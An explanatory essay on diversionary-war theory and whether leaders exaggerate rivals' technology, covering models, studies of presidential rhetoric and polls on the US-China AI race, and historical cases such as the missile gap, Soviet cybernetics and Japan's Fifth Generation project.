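In the model in *When Conflict is a Political Strategy* (Liporace, 2021), a foreign conflict makes it too dangerous for people to act on their grievances, because rebelling would mean giving in to the enemy. Liporace rejects the idea that the conflict distracts people, who still remember their grievances in this model.

In an example with invented numbers, a country produces 100 units of wealth, and a rebellion would destroy 20 percent of it. In peacetime the leader can take 20 in taxes, because people would be left with 80 whether they rebelled or not. A conflict costs the country 10, and a rebellion during it would lose 30 percent to the enemy and then destroy 20 percent of the rest. Rebels would be left with 56, so the leader can take 34 of the remaining 90 without provoking a rebellion. The leader therefore gains 14 units from a conflict that costs the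 country 10.

Voters who expect leaders to exaggerate can still have good reason to rally behind them. In Liporace's model, a leader raises tensions before choosing open war and sees whether the public voices its support. People who support the policy make it harder for themselves to rebel later, which lets the leader extract more from them without going to war. They may therefore accept higher taxes to avoid a worse conflict. But a leader who expects a rally may also be tempted to create the tensions. Liporace calls an incentive diversionary only if the leader expects the public's support and would have stayed at peace without it, and proves that such cases exist.

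The enemy has to look dangerous for this to work. One of Liporace's examples is Otto von Bismarck, who wanted the south German states to join a Prussian-led Germany. In 1870 he gave the press a falsified account of a conversation between the French ambassador and the Prussian king, which provoked France into declaring war. The southern states gave up their independence because they feared a French victory more than Prussian rule.

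Everyone in the model knows how dangerous the enemy is, so the model cannot show whether exaggeration would succeed, but it does show what a leader would gain if it did. If people in the example wrongly believed that they would lose 50 percent to the enemy by rebelling, they would expect to be left with 40, and the leader could take 50.

Race framing could have a similar effect if people believed that changing the government during the race would let the rival win. The argument is weaker for democracies, because voting out a government is much less disruptive than overthrowing one.

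### Rivals who avoid a troubled leader

Foreign governments can also recognise when a leader has reason to start a conflict. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, credit Smith (1996) with first examining how one leader's diversionary motives affect other leaders' decisions. They argue that a leader who gains at home from a conflict can credibly demand more in negotiations. Rivals who confront such a leader gain less and are more likely to end up at war, so they should wait for a better moment. This strategic avoidance could explain why researchers find so few diversionary wars.

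Leeds and Davis, in *Domestic Political Vulnerability and International Disputes*, found that politically vulnerable leaders in 18 industrialised democracies received fewer demands from other countries between 1952 and 1988. Leaders with more reason to seek a dispute therefore had fewer opportunities to do so. Chiozza and Goemans likewise found that leaders at higher risk of losing office were less likely to become targets in international crises.

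The other result weakens this explanation, because the risk of becoming a target had no detectable effect on a leader's chance of staying in office. If a crisis doesn't help the leader, rivals have no reason to fear that the leader wants one, and something else may be keeping them away.

*Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force*, a study of how rivals of the United States behaved, offers only qualified support for the idea that states avoid leaders who might seek a diversionary conflict. *Domestic Political Problems and Strategic Engagement* argues that very strong countries, and those with troubles of their own, have no need to avoid such leaders. Its tests on data from 1946 to 2000 are consistent with this.

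A study summarised by Peace Science Digest found that leaders facing riots and strikes tended to avoid their traditional adversaries and were more likely to start conflicts with more powerful states. The digest takes this as evidence that these leaders want to demonstrate competence, since they would more naturally pick an old enemy if they were trying to rally the public.

If strategic avoidance is why diversionary wars are rare, diversionary rhetoric should still be common, because a foreign government can avoid a confrontation but can't stop a leader from making a speech. China could postpone a provocative military announcement while an American president was in trouble, but its companies release AI models for commercial reasons. Diversionary rhetoric should also be easier to spot, because the leader would be issuing stronger warnings while the rival was acting more cautiously. However,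 China may well be strong enough not to bother with avoidance.

### The incumbent's dilemma

An incumbent who says that a rival is ahead takes some of the blame for it, so it is safer to claim a lead and warn of losing it. Such a claim can overstate both the current lead and the risk of losing it.

Suppose a rival is six months behind and the gap is steady. The incumbent says the country is a year ahead, but the rival will overtake it within two years unless the legislature acts. The challenger says the rival is already ahead. The incumbent has understated the rival's present capability and overstated how fast it is progressing, while the challenger has overstated the rival's present capability. A researcher who looked only at claims about the present would conclude that the incumbent was playing down the threat.

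In Glaeser's model, challengers who are unlikely to win have the strongest reason to call for war, because doing so wins them votes and they will probably never have to lead a country at war. An incumbent may then act first to stop the challenger from gaining votes this way. Glaeser finds this pattern in American history between 1896 and 1975, when Presidents William McKinley, Harry Truman and Lyndon Johnson took the country into Cuba, Korea and Vietnam in response to hawkish critics. He sees no solid evidence that incumbents in this period became more aggressive to improve their own electoral chances. If AI follows the same pattern, exaggeration will start with the opposition, and a troubled incumbent will adopt a version of it.

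An incumbent's willingness to admit that a rival is ahead should change over time. In the first months after a change of party, a new president can blame the predecessor for the gap, so overstating it carries little political risk and makes later progress look better. By the next election, the president would be responsible for the same gap. This predicts that presidents will claim to have inherited a gap early in the term and to have restored the lead later, even if the measured gap never changes.

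Voters can use the dilemma to decide whom to believe. An incumbent who admits that the rival is ahead loses by saying so, as does a challenger who concedes that the country has kept its lead. In the signalling model, no pressured speaker would make such a statement falsely, so voters should believe it completely.

### What each account predicts

Counting exaggerated claims won't show which account is right, because leaders in the signalling model exaggerate even when voters are fully rational. The public's response is better evidence, especially its response to leaders whose troubles are common knowledge. The timing of exaggeration also helps, but two published models make it harder to interpret. In Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' model, leaders are too tough in good times as well as bad, and in Glaeser's, exaggeration follows the government's plans more closely than its popularity.

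| | Diversionary account | Rational-voter account | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | More overstatement when approval or the economy falls | Little increase when voters can see the trouble; more when the truth will come out only after an election | Leaders who expect to lose office soon have least to fear from exposure |
| Target | A rival frightening enough to unite the public | A rival that voters already think may be strong | A powerful and familiar rival, such as China for American leaders |
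| Kind of claim | Vivid claims about the rival's hostile aims and rapid progress | Claims that nobody can check before the vote | More exaggeration of intentions, secret work and forecasts than of released systems |
| Speaker | Mainly incumbents in trouble | Anyone with something to gain, including challengers | Incumbents claim a shrinking lead and avoid admitting that they are behind |
| Public response | Alarm and support for the leader both rise for a while | A weak response to leaders in visible trouble, and a strong one to statements that hurt the speaker | The strongest response comes from people who know least about the leader's situation |

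## Statistics and experiments: leaders' rhetoric and the public's response

Chiozza and Goemans found that insecure leaders start fewer crises than secure ones, but their data left out speeches. Other researchers have counted leaders' statements in newspaper archives and on social media and compared the counts with the leaders' troubles at home. Separate studies, mostly surveys, examine how the public responds.

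### Presidents and the misery index

*Diversionary cheap talk* (Carter 2020) tests whether American presidents criticise foreign countries more when the economy is doing badly. "Cheap talk" is game theory's term for statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker. To build a long record of what presidents had said about other countries, Carter used software to identify about 50,000 American foreign policy events between 1851 and 2010 from two-to-four-sentence summaries of 1.3 million *New York Times* articles. A report that a president had condemned the Soviet Union, for example, would count as a verbal conflict between the two countries. Her test of presidents' rhetoric covers 1945 to 2010.

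Carter measures domestic pressure with the misery index, which is the unemployment rate plus the inflation rate. If 6 percent of workers are unemployed and prices are rising by 4 percent a year, the index is 10. Carter argues that a high index threatens a president's popularity in a way other troubles do not. Researchers on diversion had already used the index for decades, so she is less likely to have chosen it because it fitted her result.

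Carter found that presidents criticise foreign countries more as the index rises, and aim the criticism at historical rivals. She argues, much as Simmel might have, that they choose old rivals because these make the difference between "us" and "them" most obvious. Her list of rivals leaves out Canada, Peru, Libya and several other countries with which the United States had disputes, because none of them seriously threatened US interests. Only 3 percent of months in the data contained no verbal conflict, so presidents criticise other countries in good times too, and the finding concerns only how much they do so.

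She also found that Democratic presidents use this kind of talk most often and gain most from it. She argues that voters outside a Democratic president's core support want a hawkish foreign policy but already expect one from Republicans, so a Republican gains less by attacking Moscow.

This result also fits the rational-voter account. Suppose voters think there is a 30 percent chance that a rival has become dangerous. Suppose also that all presidents criticise a dangerous rival, while Republicans criticise a harmless one 80 percent of the time and Democrats 20 percent. By the formula in the signalling model, voters should put the chance of danger at 35 percent (30 in 86) after a Republican's criticism and 68 percent (30 in 44) after a Democrat's. The Democrat's warning is more informative because it is less expected, so voters who reason well should respond to it more.

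The fit is incomplete, because voters can see when the economy is bad and should then discount a Democrat's warnings as well. Carter's result therefore fits voters who consider a president's party but not the state of the economy. The opposition may also be more willing to listen to a Democrat. Carter notes that about half of Republicans trusted the federal government to handle international problems under Barack Obama, compared with about 35 percent of Democrats under Donald Trump. That comparison covers only two presidents, and most of it comes from after her data end.

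Morgan and Bickers, who studied the use of force, thought that presidents act to keep their own party's support. Carter's explanation is that presidents are trying to win over the other side. Both could be right if presidents use force to reassure supporters and words to attract opponents, but neither study tests that.

Carter's data count criticism, which need not involve overstatement, and this matters when applying them to claims about AI. A president who condemns the Soviet Union for jailing dissidents, for example, is not making a claim about its missiles.

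Economic trouble can also coincide with foreign crises, which makes it hard to tell whether a president is responding to the economy or to the rival. In 1980, when Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, was president, the misery index was close to its highest. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, which any president would have denounced. High oil prices, caused partly by turmoil abroad, had also pushed up inflation.

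Newspapers report only some of what a president says. If a president criticises a rival ten times every month, and editors print four of the remarks in a good month and six in a bad one, the data will show a 50 percent increase that never happened. The bias could also run the other way, since news of layoffs may push foreign stories out of the paper and make the measured increase smaller than the true one.

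Studying presidents' own words avoids this last difficulty. In *Presidential Saber Rattling*, Wood used software and human readers to code every foreign policy sentence that presidents uttered from April 1945 to December 2008. He counted 4,269 threats against nineteen countries, about 67 a year, and related them to conditions abroad and at home. His method would suit claims about AI well. A researcher could search similar transcripts for sentences about a rival's capabilities and check each one against an estimate from the same month.

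Similar evidence exists for leaders outside the United States. *Diversionary Escalation* draws on 1.8 million incidents that international observers recorded in eastern Ukraine between 2015 and 2022, and finds evidence that the Russian government used separatist violence there to divert attention from unrest and opposition protests at home. Inflammatory coverage of Ukraine in Russian media also increased with opposition protest. Russia's response to protest, which included both words and force, differs from the Chinese record that Fravel describes.

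### Scandals and a president's posts

Social media gives researchers the exact time and wording of what a leader says, with no editor in between. *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion* (Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker, 2020) covers Trump's first two years in office, from January 2017 to January 2019. The threat to him was special prosecutor Robert Mueller's investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible links with Trump's campaign.

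Before running the analysis, the researchers chose to measure diversion by three words that stood for Trump's favourite subjects: "China", "jobs" and "immigration". They then compared how often these words appeared in his tweets each day with how often the *New York Times* and ABC's evening news mentioned Russia or Mueller.

Trump used the three words more on days with more coverage of the investigation, with about 0.2 more uses for each additional ABC headline. Coverage of the investigation fell slightly the following day. The pattern did not appear for Brexit or other subjects that posed no danger to him. A second analysis covered all the words in his tweets, since a president might divert attention with any subject.

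If Trump was trying to change the subject, the estimated benefit to him was tiny. For the *New York Times*, 100 additional mentions of Russia or Mueller were associated with 1.2 more uses of the three words, and each use was associated with 0.4 fewer mentions the next day, a reduction of about half a mention per 100. The estimate for the *Times* fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the one for the two outlets combined met it.

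The study is less relevant to the question of rival AI than the word "China" in its list suggests. Trump mostly mentioned China when discussing trade, and the main result pools the three words, so it can't show that "China" accounted for the effect. A tweet praising a trade deal with Beijing would count as a diversion, even though it would make China look less threatening.

Peterson (2025), in *Distracting from the Epstein files*, applied the idea to Trump's second term and his own platform, Truth Social. In 2025 Trump was under pressure, including from Republicans in Congress, to release government files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. Peterson asked whether Trump's provocations were a response to the scandal or an "always-on circus", in which he posts provocatively regardless of the news.

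He measured how unusual Trump's posts were on a given day:

1. A language model converted each post into a list of 384 numbers, arranged so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. Peterson compared each day's posts with those of the previous seven days. A day that looked very different from the week before it scored high on novelty.
3. He counted how often the word "Epstein" came up on Fox News, per thousand words of transcript.
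4. He estimated how novelty changed on the day of the coverage and the three days after, allowing for the day of the week, the month, the number of posts and the novelty of the past week.

The final sample has 256 days between October 2024 and October 2025. When Fox coverage rose by one standard deviation, about seven more mentions in a day, novelty rose by 0.28 standard deviations over the four days. Novelty jumped on the first day, fell back on the second and then stayed slightly high. Peterson also found that future coverage did not predict today's posts, which it would have done if Trump's posts were driving the news. Coverage of Taylor Swift and college basketball had no significant effect.

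The effect was strong for Fox News and Google searches. For CNN and MSNBC, whose coverage is less friendly to Trump, it was about a third as large and not statistically significant. This fits Morgan and Bickers's argument that presidents worry most about their own coalition. Peterson is cautious about the comparison because his design does not test whether the outlets differ.

His measure also can't distinguish a change of subject from a change of tone, so a day of unusually angry posts about Epstein himself would score high. He doesn't claim to know Trump's intentions, and some other event may have influenced both Fox and Trump on the same days. But he does show that Trump's behaviour changes with the scandal, which is evidence against the view that Trump behaves this way all the time.

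Peterson's examples of possible distractions are mostly domestic. Trump accused Obama of treason, mused about stripping the comedian Rosie O'Donnell of her citizenship, sent federal troops into Washington and released old files on the Kennedy assassinations. A president who wants to change the subject has plenty of topics that are more entertaining and easier to understand than Chinese AI. Even if Trump diverts attention from scandals, it doesn't follow that scandals make him exaggerate what Chinese laboratories can do.

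### Why people rally

None of these studies of leaders shows why the public would respond. Colaresi (2007) begins *The Benefit of the Doubt* with the puzzle that democracies are supposed to make better foreign policy because voters hold leaders to account, yet voters tend to support a leader in a crisis almost by reflex. Earlier theories had explained this support as an emotional and automatic reaction.

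Colaresi offers an informational explanation instead. In a crisis, the leader knows much more than the public, and citizens have to decide whether to trust a claim they can't check. If they expect to find out later whether the leader misled them, they can reasonably give the leader the benefit of the doubt, because a leader who is likely to be caught has less reason to lie. Rallies should therefore be larger when the public is more likely to learn the truth later. He found support for this in rallies behind American presidents.

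The signalling model leads to a similar conclusion. If Colaresi is right, rallies alone don't prove that the public is gullible, and researchers have to look at when they happen. The public should then respond more to a warning about an AI model that anyone can test than to one about a secret military project, while a purely emotional public might well do the opposite.

It is doubtful that a threat from China unites Americans. A study summarised by National Affairs used opinion polls and a survey experiment that made a security threat from China more prominent. It concluded that foreign threats do little to explain how hostile Americans are to the other party, and that people's reactions depend on the domestic politics of the moment. This undermines the version of the diversionary account in which a threat makes people set aside their quarrels. A leader might still benefit if the threat only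 rouses existing supporters.

### Experiments on the AI race

In an experiment, unlike in any of the studies of presidents, the researcher can decide at random who hears a message, so a difference between the groups must come from the message or from chance.

An early example comes from a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, first told everyone that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They then randomly assigned some respondents to read a short news article, of which there were three versions:

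- A senior National Security Council official said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and called for using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. Americans weakly agreed with both. The two ratings were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so most people did not see the policies as alternatives.

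Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. No other message, including the official's call to stay ahead of China, had a clear effect.

This is only limited evidence against the diversionary account. The official's message is the kind that a government would use, but everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measures only what the official's words added. The results for Musk and Hawking are also hard to interpret. Both warned of the same catastrophic war, but only Musk's warning worked, which could be due to the speaker, to Hawking's added appeal to common humanity or to chance.

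None of the three articles put a figure on China's capabilities. In a separate question, Zhang and Dafoe asked each respondent to compare either American or Chinese AI research with that of other industrialised countries. Forty-six percent called American research above average or the best in the world, and 52 percent said the same of Chinese research. Zhang and Dafoe thought that news stories about China catching up might explain this, and that exaggeration could worsen tensions. They recommended that future experiments test how accurate information about the two countries' capabilities affects opinion.

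Later work suggests that messages can change what Americans want from AI policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment. The good news made people less supportive of regulating AI and more supportive of subsidies for adopting it. Fixed opinions therefore don't explain the weak effect of the official's message in 2019. People may learn something new from messages about the environment, whereas by now they have heard about the race with China many times.

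*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a more relevant experiment, in which 42 readers of LessWrong, an online forum popular with people interested in AI risk, estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. The researcher first asked about half of them to imagine being the US president and hearing from advisers that China had made an AI breakthrough. Going by the title, this may have raised their estimates, the opposite of what a leader hoping to rouse the country would want. But with about 21 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more, and these readers had thought about AI far more than most voters. The result is little more than a reason to run a larger, more representative experiment.

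### What people already believe

Many Americans were already worried about China leading in AI, which leaves less room for a warning to increase their concern. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 38 percent of 2,000 people surveyed chose 10 when asked how concerned they would be, on a scale from 0 to 10, if China became the world leader in AI. No warning could raise those people's answers, so an experiment that measured only average concern might find a small effect, and researchers might wrongly conclude that people had discounted the warning.

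People who knew more about AI attached more importance to American leadership, but were no more or less worried about China. RAND concludes that the worry comes from general attitudes to China. If so, a false claim about a Chinese model, or a correction of it, may do little to change how worried people are.

A year later, Pew Research Center (2026) found that three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, though many were unsure. Trump had been insisting that the United States was ahead. Voters may discount a president's boasts, as the rational-voter account predicts, or most of them may never have heard his. Pew Research Center also found that 54 percent of Republicans, but only 34 percent of Democrats, thought it important for the United States to lead. A message about the race may therefore affect the two parties differently, and a national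 average could hide both effects.

Polls that mention China in the question can't show how that mention affects the answers. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026), a Change Research survey, found that most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, took an earlier poll as evidence that the Chinese threat can soften support for restrictions. Measuring the effect of mentioning China would require an experiment in which a random half of the sample gets the same question without it.

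Few surveys of AI attitudes in China have examined how people respond to leaders' claims about rivals. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including China and the United States, in which respondents judged proposed rules with randomly varied features. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and respondents in all three preferred that governments rather than companies be in charge. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, also including China and the United States, on military uses of AI. It measured hawkishness and trust in major powers, which could affect how people respond to a warning about a rival, but did not test such warnings. Chinese respondents may also be reluctant to speak openly about their government, so an experiment there would need to protect their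 anonymity and allow for guarded answers.

### A test that could separate the accounts

An experiment could directly compare warnings from leaders in trouble with warnings from secure ones. The researcher would randomly assign whether respondents read the president's claim about a rival's AI, and whether they first learn that the president's approval has fallen or that it is holding up. Only the rational-voter account predicts that the claim will persuade fewer of the respondents who learn that approval has fallen.

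The following invented results would support the rational-voter account:

| What respondents learn about the president | Back the subsidy without the claim | Back the subsidy after the claim | Effect of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval is holding up | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| Approval has fallen | 45% | 50% | 5 points |

The researcher wants to measure the gap between the two effects, which is 5 points. Because this gap is a difference between two differences, the researcher would need a large sample, about 3,100 people in each of the four groups or 12,500 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 500 people in each group, or 2,000 in all, the smallest gap the experiment could reliably detect would be about 12.5 points, which is larger than the whole effect of the claim in this example.

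Researchers would also need to ask respondents separately how strong they think the rival is, whether they support the policy and whether they approve of the president. A claim might raise fear of the rival without helping the leader, so it would work as a warning but not as a diversion. They could measure the effect of overstatement itself by giving some respondents the official's figure and others an independent estimate from the same month. If a real official had made a false claim, researchers would not have to invent one.

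## Past claims about rival technology, checked against opened archives

Historians can now compare public claims from several older disputes over a rival's technology with the secret estimates of the time and with what the rival had built.

### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. This belief in a "missile gap" grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, published by the CIA, reprints a once-secret CIA history of the episode and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who explains where the bomber numbers came from. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new long-range bombers. Air Force intelligence officers guessed that the Soviets had about twice that number and that the factory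 made them in batches of ten. They also believed that the Soviets wanted to hit a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. In 1956 the intelligence agencies therefore forecast up to 500 Soviet bombers within four or five years.

CIA economists found the mistake in the Soviet bomber forecast by reading tail numbers in photographs. The last two digits ran from 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never from 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, so the factory was making batches of five. The Air Force resisted this conclusion until the autumn of 1957, when the Soviets had just tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The agencies then dropped the bomber forecast and predicted that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 if they rushed. Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence had essentially reused its bomber number for missiles.

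By early 1960 the agencies had lowered the forecast, though the Air Force dissented from the later years. These are their figures for missiles ready on launchers:

| Date | Launchers the Soviets really had | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

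The ICBM forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The first Soviet ICBM was reliable but too bulky to install widely, and Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a smaller one. American analysts did not know about that decision, but by 1963 they knew that the Soviets had put the first missile on only four launchers, all at one complex, according to records published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

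### Kennedy's claims and what he had heard

Democratic senators led the public campaign about the missile gap. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy (1958) warned that the years of greatest danger would be 1960 to 1964, when the Soviets would have "several times as many" missiles. By his formula, deterrence would hold as long as Soviet striking power, Soviet defences and American vulnerability added up to no more than American striking power, American defences and Soviet vulnerability. He gave no units for these quantities, so nobody could check his conclusion that the balance would tip heavily against the United States.

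In 1958, the United States planned to have 65 Atlas ICBMs ready by 1961, and the official forecast of 500 Soviet missiles was nearly eight times that. Two years later, Kennedy (1960), in *Excerpts of Speech by Senator John F. Kennedy, American Legion Convention*, said that the Soviets would soon be outproducing the United States "two or three to one" in missiles. The agencies' joint forecast of 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961 was 2.2 to 3.1 times the planned 65. According to the text in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, all the agencies thought a larger force unlikely. Kennedy's numbers were badly wrong, but he was repeating the government's own error. On these figures, his numbers did not exceed the best official estimate, so they hardly count as overstatements.

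Kennedy did leave out the disagreement behind the forecast. Army and Navy intelligence expected only about 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, fewer than the planned American force, so on their figures there was no gap. He told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that "every objective expert" had found the country to be slipping. He may not have known about the lower estimates, since Kaplan reports that senators heard only the Air Force's figures and did not know how far the agencies disagreed.

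How much Kennedy knew by then is still disputed. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the story that he learned the truth only as president, because Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, had briefed him for two hours on 23 July 1960. Dulles wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower that Kennedy had asked how the United States stood in the missile race, and that he had told Kennedy to ask the Defense Department. By Dulles's account, then, Kennedy heard only about the Soviet side, which was not enough to tell him whether there was a gap. Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* therefore seems to go too far in saying that CIA briefers told him during the campaign that there was no gap.

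Reeves has a better case about the following winter. Eisenhower told Kennedy the day before the inauguration that the gap did not exist, and in February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, told reporters the same. When asked about it on 8 February, Kennedy said it would be "premature to reach a judgment". Reeves calls this a lie. But that June the agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers, and the Air Force estimated at least 120, so a cautious president could have given the same answer honestly. The doubt was useful to Kennedy, though. According to AbeBooks's description of a book by Christopher Preble, the scare helped him win two extra defence appropriations within months, which together raised the budget by more than 15 percent.

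### An incumbent who played the threat down

Eisenhower does not fit the diversionary account well. A recession in 1957 and 1958 cut his approval rating to around 50 percent, and his party lost heavily in the 1958 congressional elections. By the end of the decade, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*, many Americans doubted that his policies could halt Communist expansion. Yet he spent three years insisting that the danger from Soviet missiles was smaller than his critics believed, when the diversionary account would lead us to expect him to exaggerate it.

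Eisenhower had evidence for this. When the charges began to spread in 1958, he had his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, look into what had happened to the bomber gap, and Goodpaster reported that the old forecasts had relied on false assumptions about Soviet factories. But Eisenhower also had political reasons to reassure the public. He wanted to hold down defence spending, and an incumbent takes the blame for a rival's lead. He could not run again, but his vice president, Richard Nixon, was the Republican candidate in 1960.

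Eisenhower's administration was not consistent about the missile gap. In 1959 his defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Kennedy later suggested, on a White House tape quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, that the Eisenhower administration had helped to spread the idea. Still, Eisenhower resisted the claim and his opponents pressed it, as we would expect from Glaeser's model of challengers.

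Eisenhower could not prove in public that there was no missile gap, because his best evidence came from secret U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union. He never told Stuart Symington, the Democratic senator who pushed the missile gap charge hardest, about the flights. Even the U-2 had photographed too little territory to show that there were no missiles. Analysts needed satellites for that, and the first successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing.

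Khrushchev's boasts convinced professionals as well as the public. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and in June the CIA's analysts accepted this as fact.

In September 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet missile force to between 10 and 25 launchers (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21*, 1961). Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, leaked the new figure. Voters had elected Kennedy ten months earlier. The case fits the argument that politicians benefit from exaggerating when the truth will come out only after the election, although Kennedy may have believed his own claims.

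### Worst cases and budgets

Neither of the two main explanations for the missile gap depends on domestic trouble. One is the habit of estimating the worst case. In January 1960 McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap after all, because the agencies had begun to estimate what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the Senate hearing that followed, demanded to know why "the yardstick" had changed. The change was sensible, but because officials had already publicised the higher figure, the lower one looked like a political trick.

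Even the new method relied on estimates of what the Soviets could do. The early 1960 forecast assumed one missile factory at the low end and two at the high end. Nobody had seen a finished missile site away from the test range, and a working group that checked about 95 suspected locations that spring could confirm only the range itself. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated from American experience that a force of 500 would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have been easy to notice. The Air Force replied that the missiles were in places nobody had photographed, which no one could disprove while most of the country remained unseen.

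The other explanation is money. In August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a forecast for mid-1963, and their figures lined up with their interests:

| Who made the forecast | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963 | What a large Soviet force meant for them |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 700 | More American missiles and bombers, which the Air Force would run |
| CIA director | 400 | No weapons programme to gain or lose |
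| Army and Navy | 200 | A larger share of the budget for the Air Force, at their expense |

The true figure was 91. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which flew the Air Force's nuclear bombers, went further still and gave briefings about missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Symington's informant, Thomas Lanphier, worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile.

Kaplan makes a strong case that budgets influenced the estimates, but they do not explain all of the error. The CIA had no missile programme to fund, yet its estimate was still more than four times too high. Its analysts were eager to break into strategic forecasting, which the military had controlled, and they shared the Air Force's belief that the Soviets were preparing to attack. British intelligence did poorly on medium-range missiles for most of the period, but it judged the Soviet ICBM programme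 more accurately from much the same raw material, so the evidence alone did not dictate the American estimate.

The Cato Institute chapter describes a hopeful theory in which competing interests limit exaggeration, because a service that stands to lose money from another's inflated claims will correct them. The Army and Navy did correct the Air Force, but in the footnotes of a secret document. The chapter itself predicts, less hopefully, that organisations tied to a threat will keep promoting it, or one like it, after it fades. The Air Force did this in September 1961, when it still put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers despite the satellite evidence. One of its four reasons was that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". This treats intentions as proof of weapons, a form of circular logic that Kaufmann lists as a warning sign.

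In its 1968 talking paper *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA accepted that intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but denied that they caused it, blaming the shock of the Soviet missile and space launches. The CIA had a reason to defend its record, but Sputnik does explain the timing better than Eisenhower's popularity does. The Air Force consistently wanted more bombers, so that demand doesn't explain the timing. The recession and the Soviet launches came within months of each other, so a study that only compared alarm with the state of the economy would have attributed some of Sputnik's effect to the recession.

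### Soviet cybernetics

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, became fashionable in the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes this as part of a wider enthusiasm for science after Stalin's death. Soviet planners hoped computers would at last let them manage the economy, which had 50,000 industrial units and 27,000 farms, according to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*.

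American officials took the plans seriously. Gerovitch (2008) describes how the CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics, and how that branch reported on plans for a "Unified Information Net". In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian and close adviser to Kennedy, drew on these reports in an internal memo. He wrote that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give Moscow "a tremendous advantage", and feared that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be running whole Soviet industries.

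In 1970 the Soviet leadership declined to pay for the full version of a national computer network. Ministries built separate systems that could not work together, and the Soviet computer industry had turned to copying IBM machines. The CIA was right that Soviet scientists wanted such a network, but it mistakenly assumed the state would carry out their plans.

Schlesinger's memo shows a weakness in the standard test of an official's honesty, which compares public words with private ones. His private words were as exaggerated as any speech, so Kennedy would have passed the test if he had repeated them on television. The memo was not meant to distract the public, since Kennedy was popular in October 1962 and Schlesinger was writing to colleagues.

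### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The machines were meant to reason by logic, use many processors at once, and eventually understand speech and translate between languages. The ministry had presented its plans to foreign scientists at a conference in Tokyo in 1981, so there was no secret to find in the archives.

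The most prominent warning came from outside government. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that the United States could lose its lead in computing to Japan unless it matched the scale of Japan's effort. Feigenbaum had a stake in the US response because he was a leading researcher in the field and had helped found companies that sold AI software.

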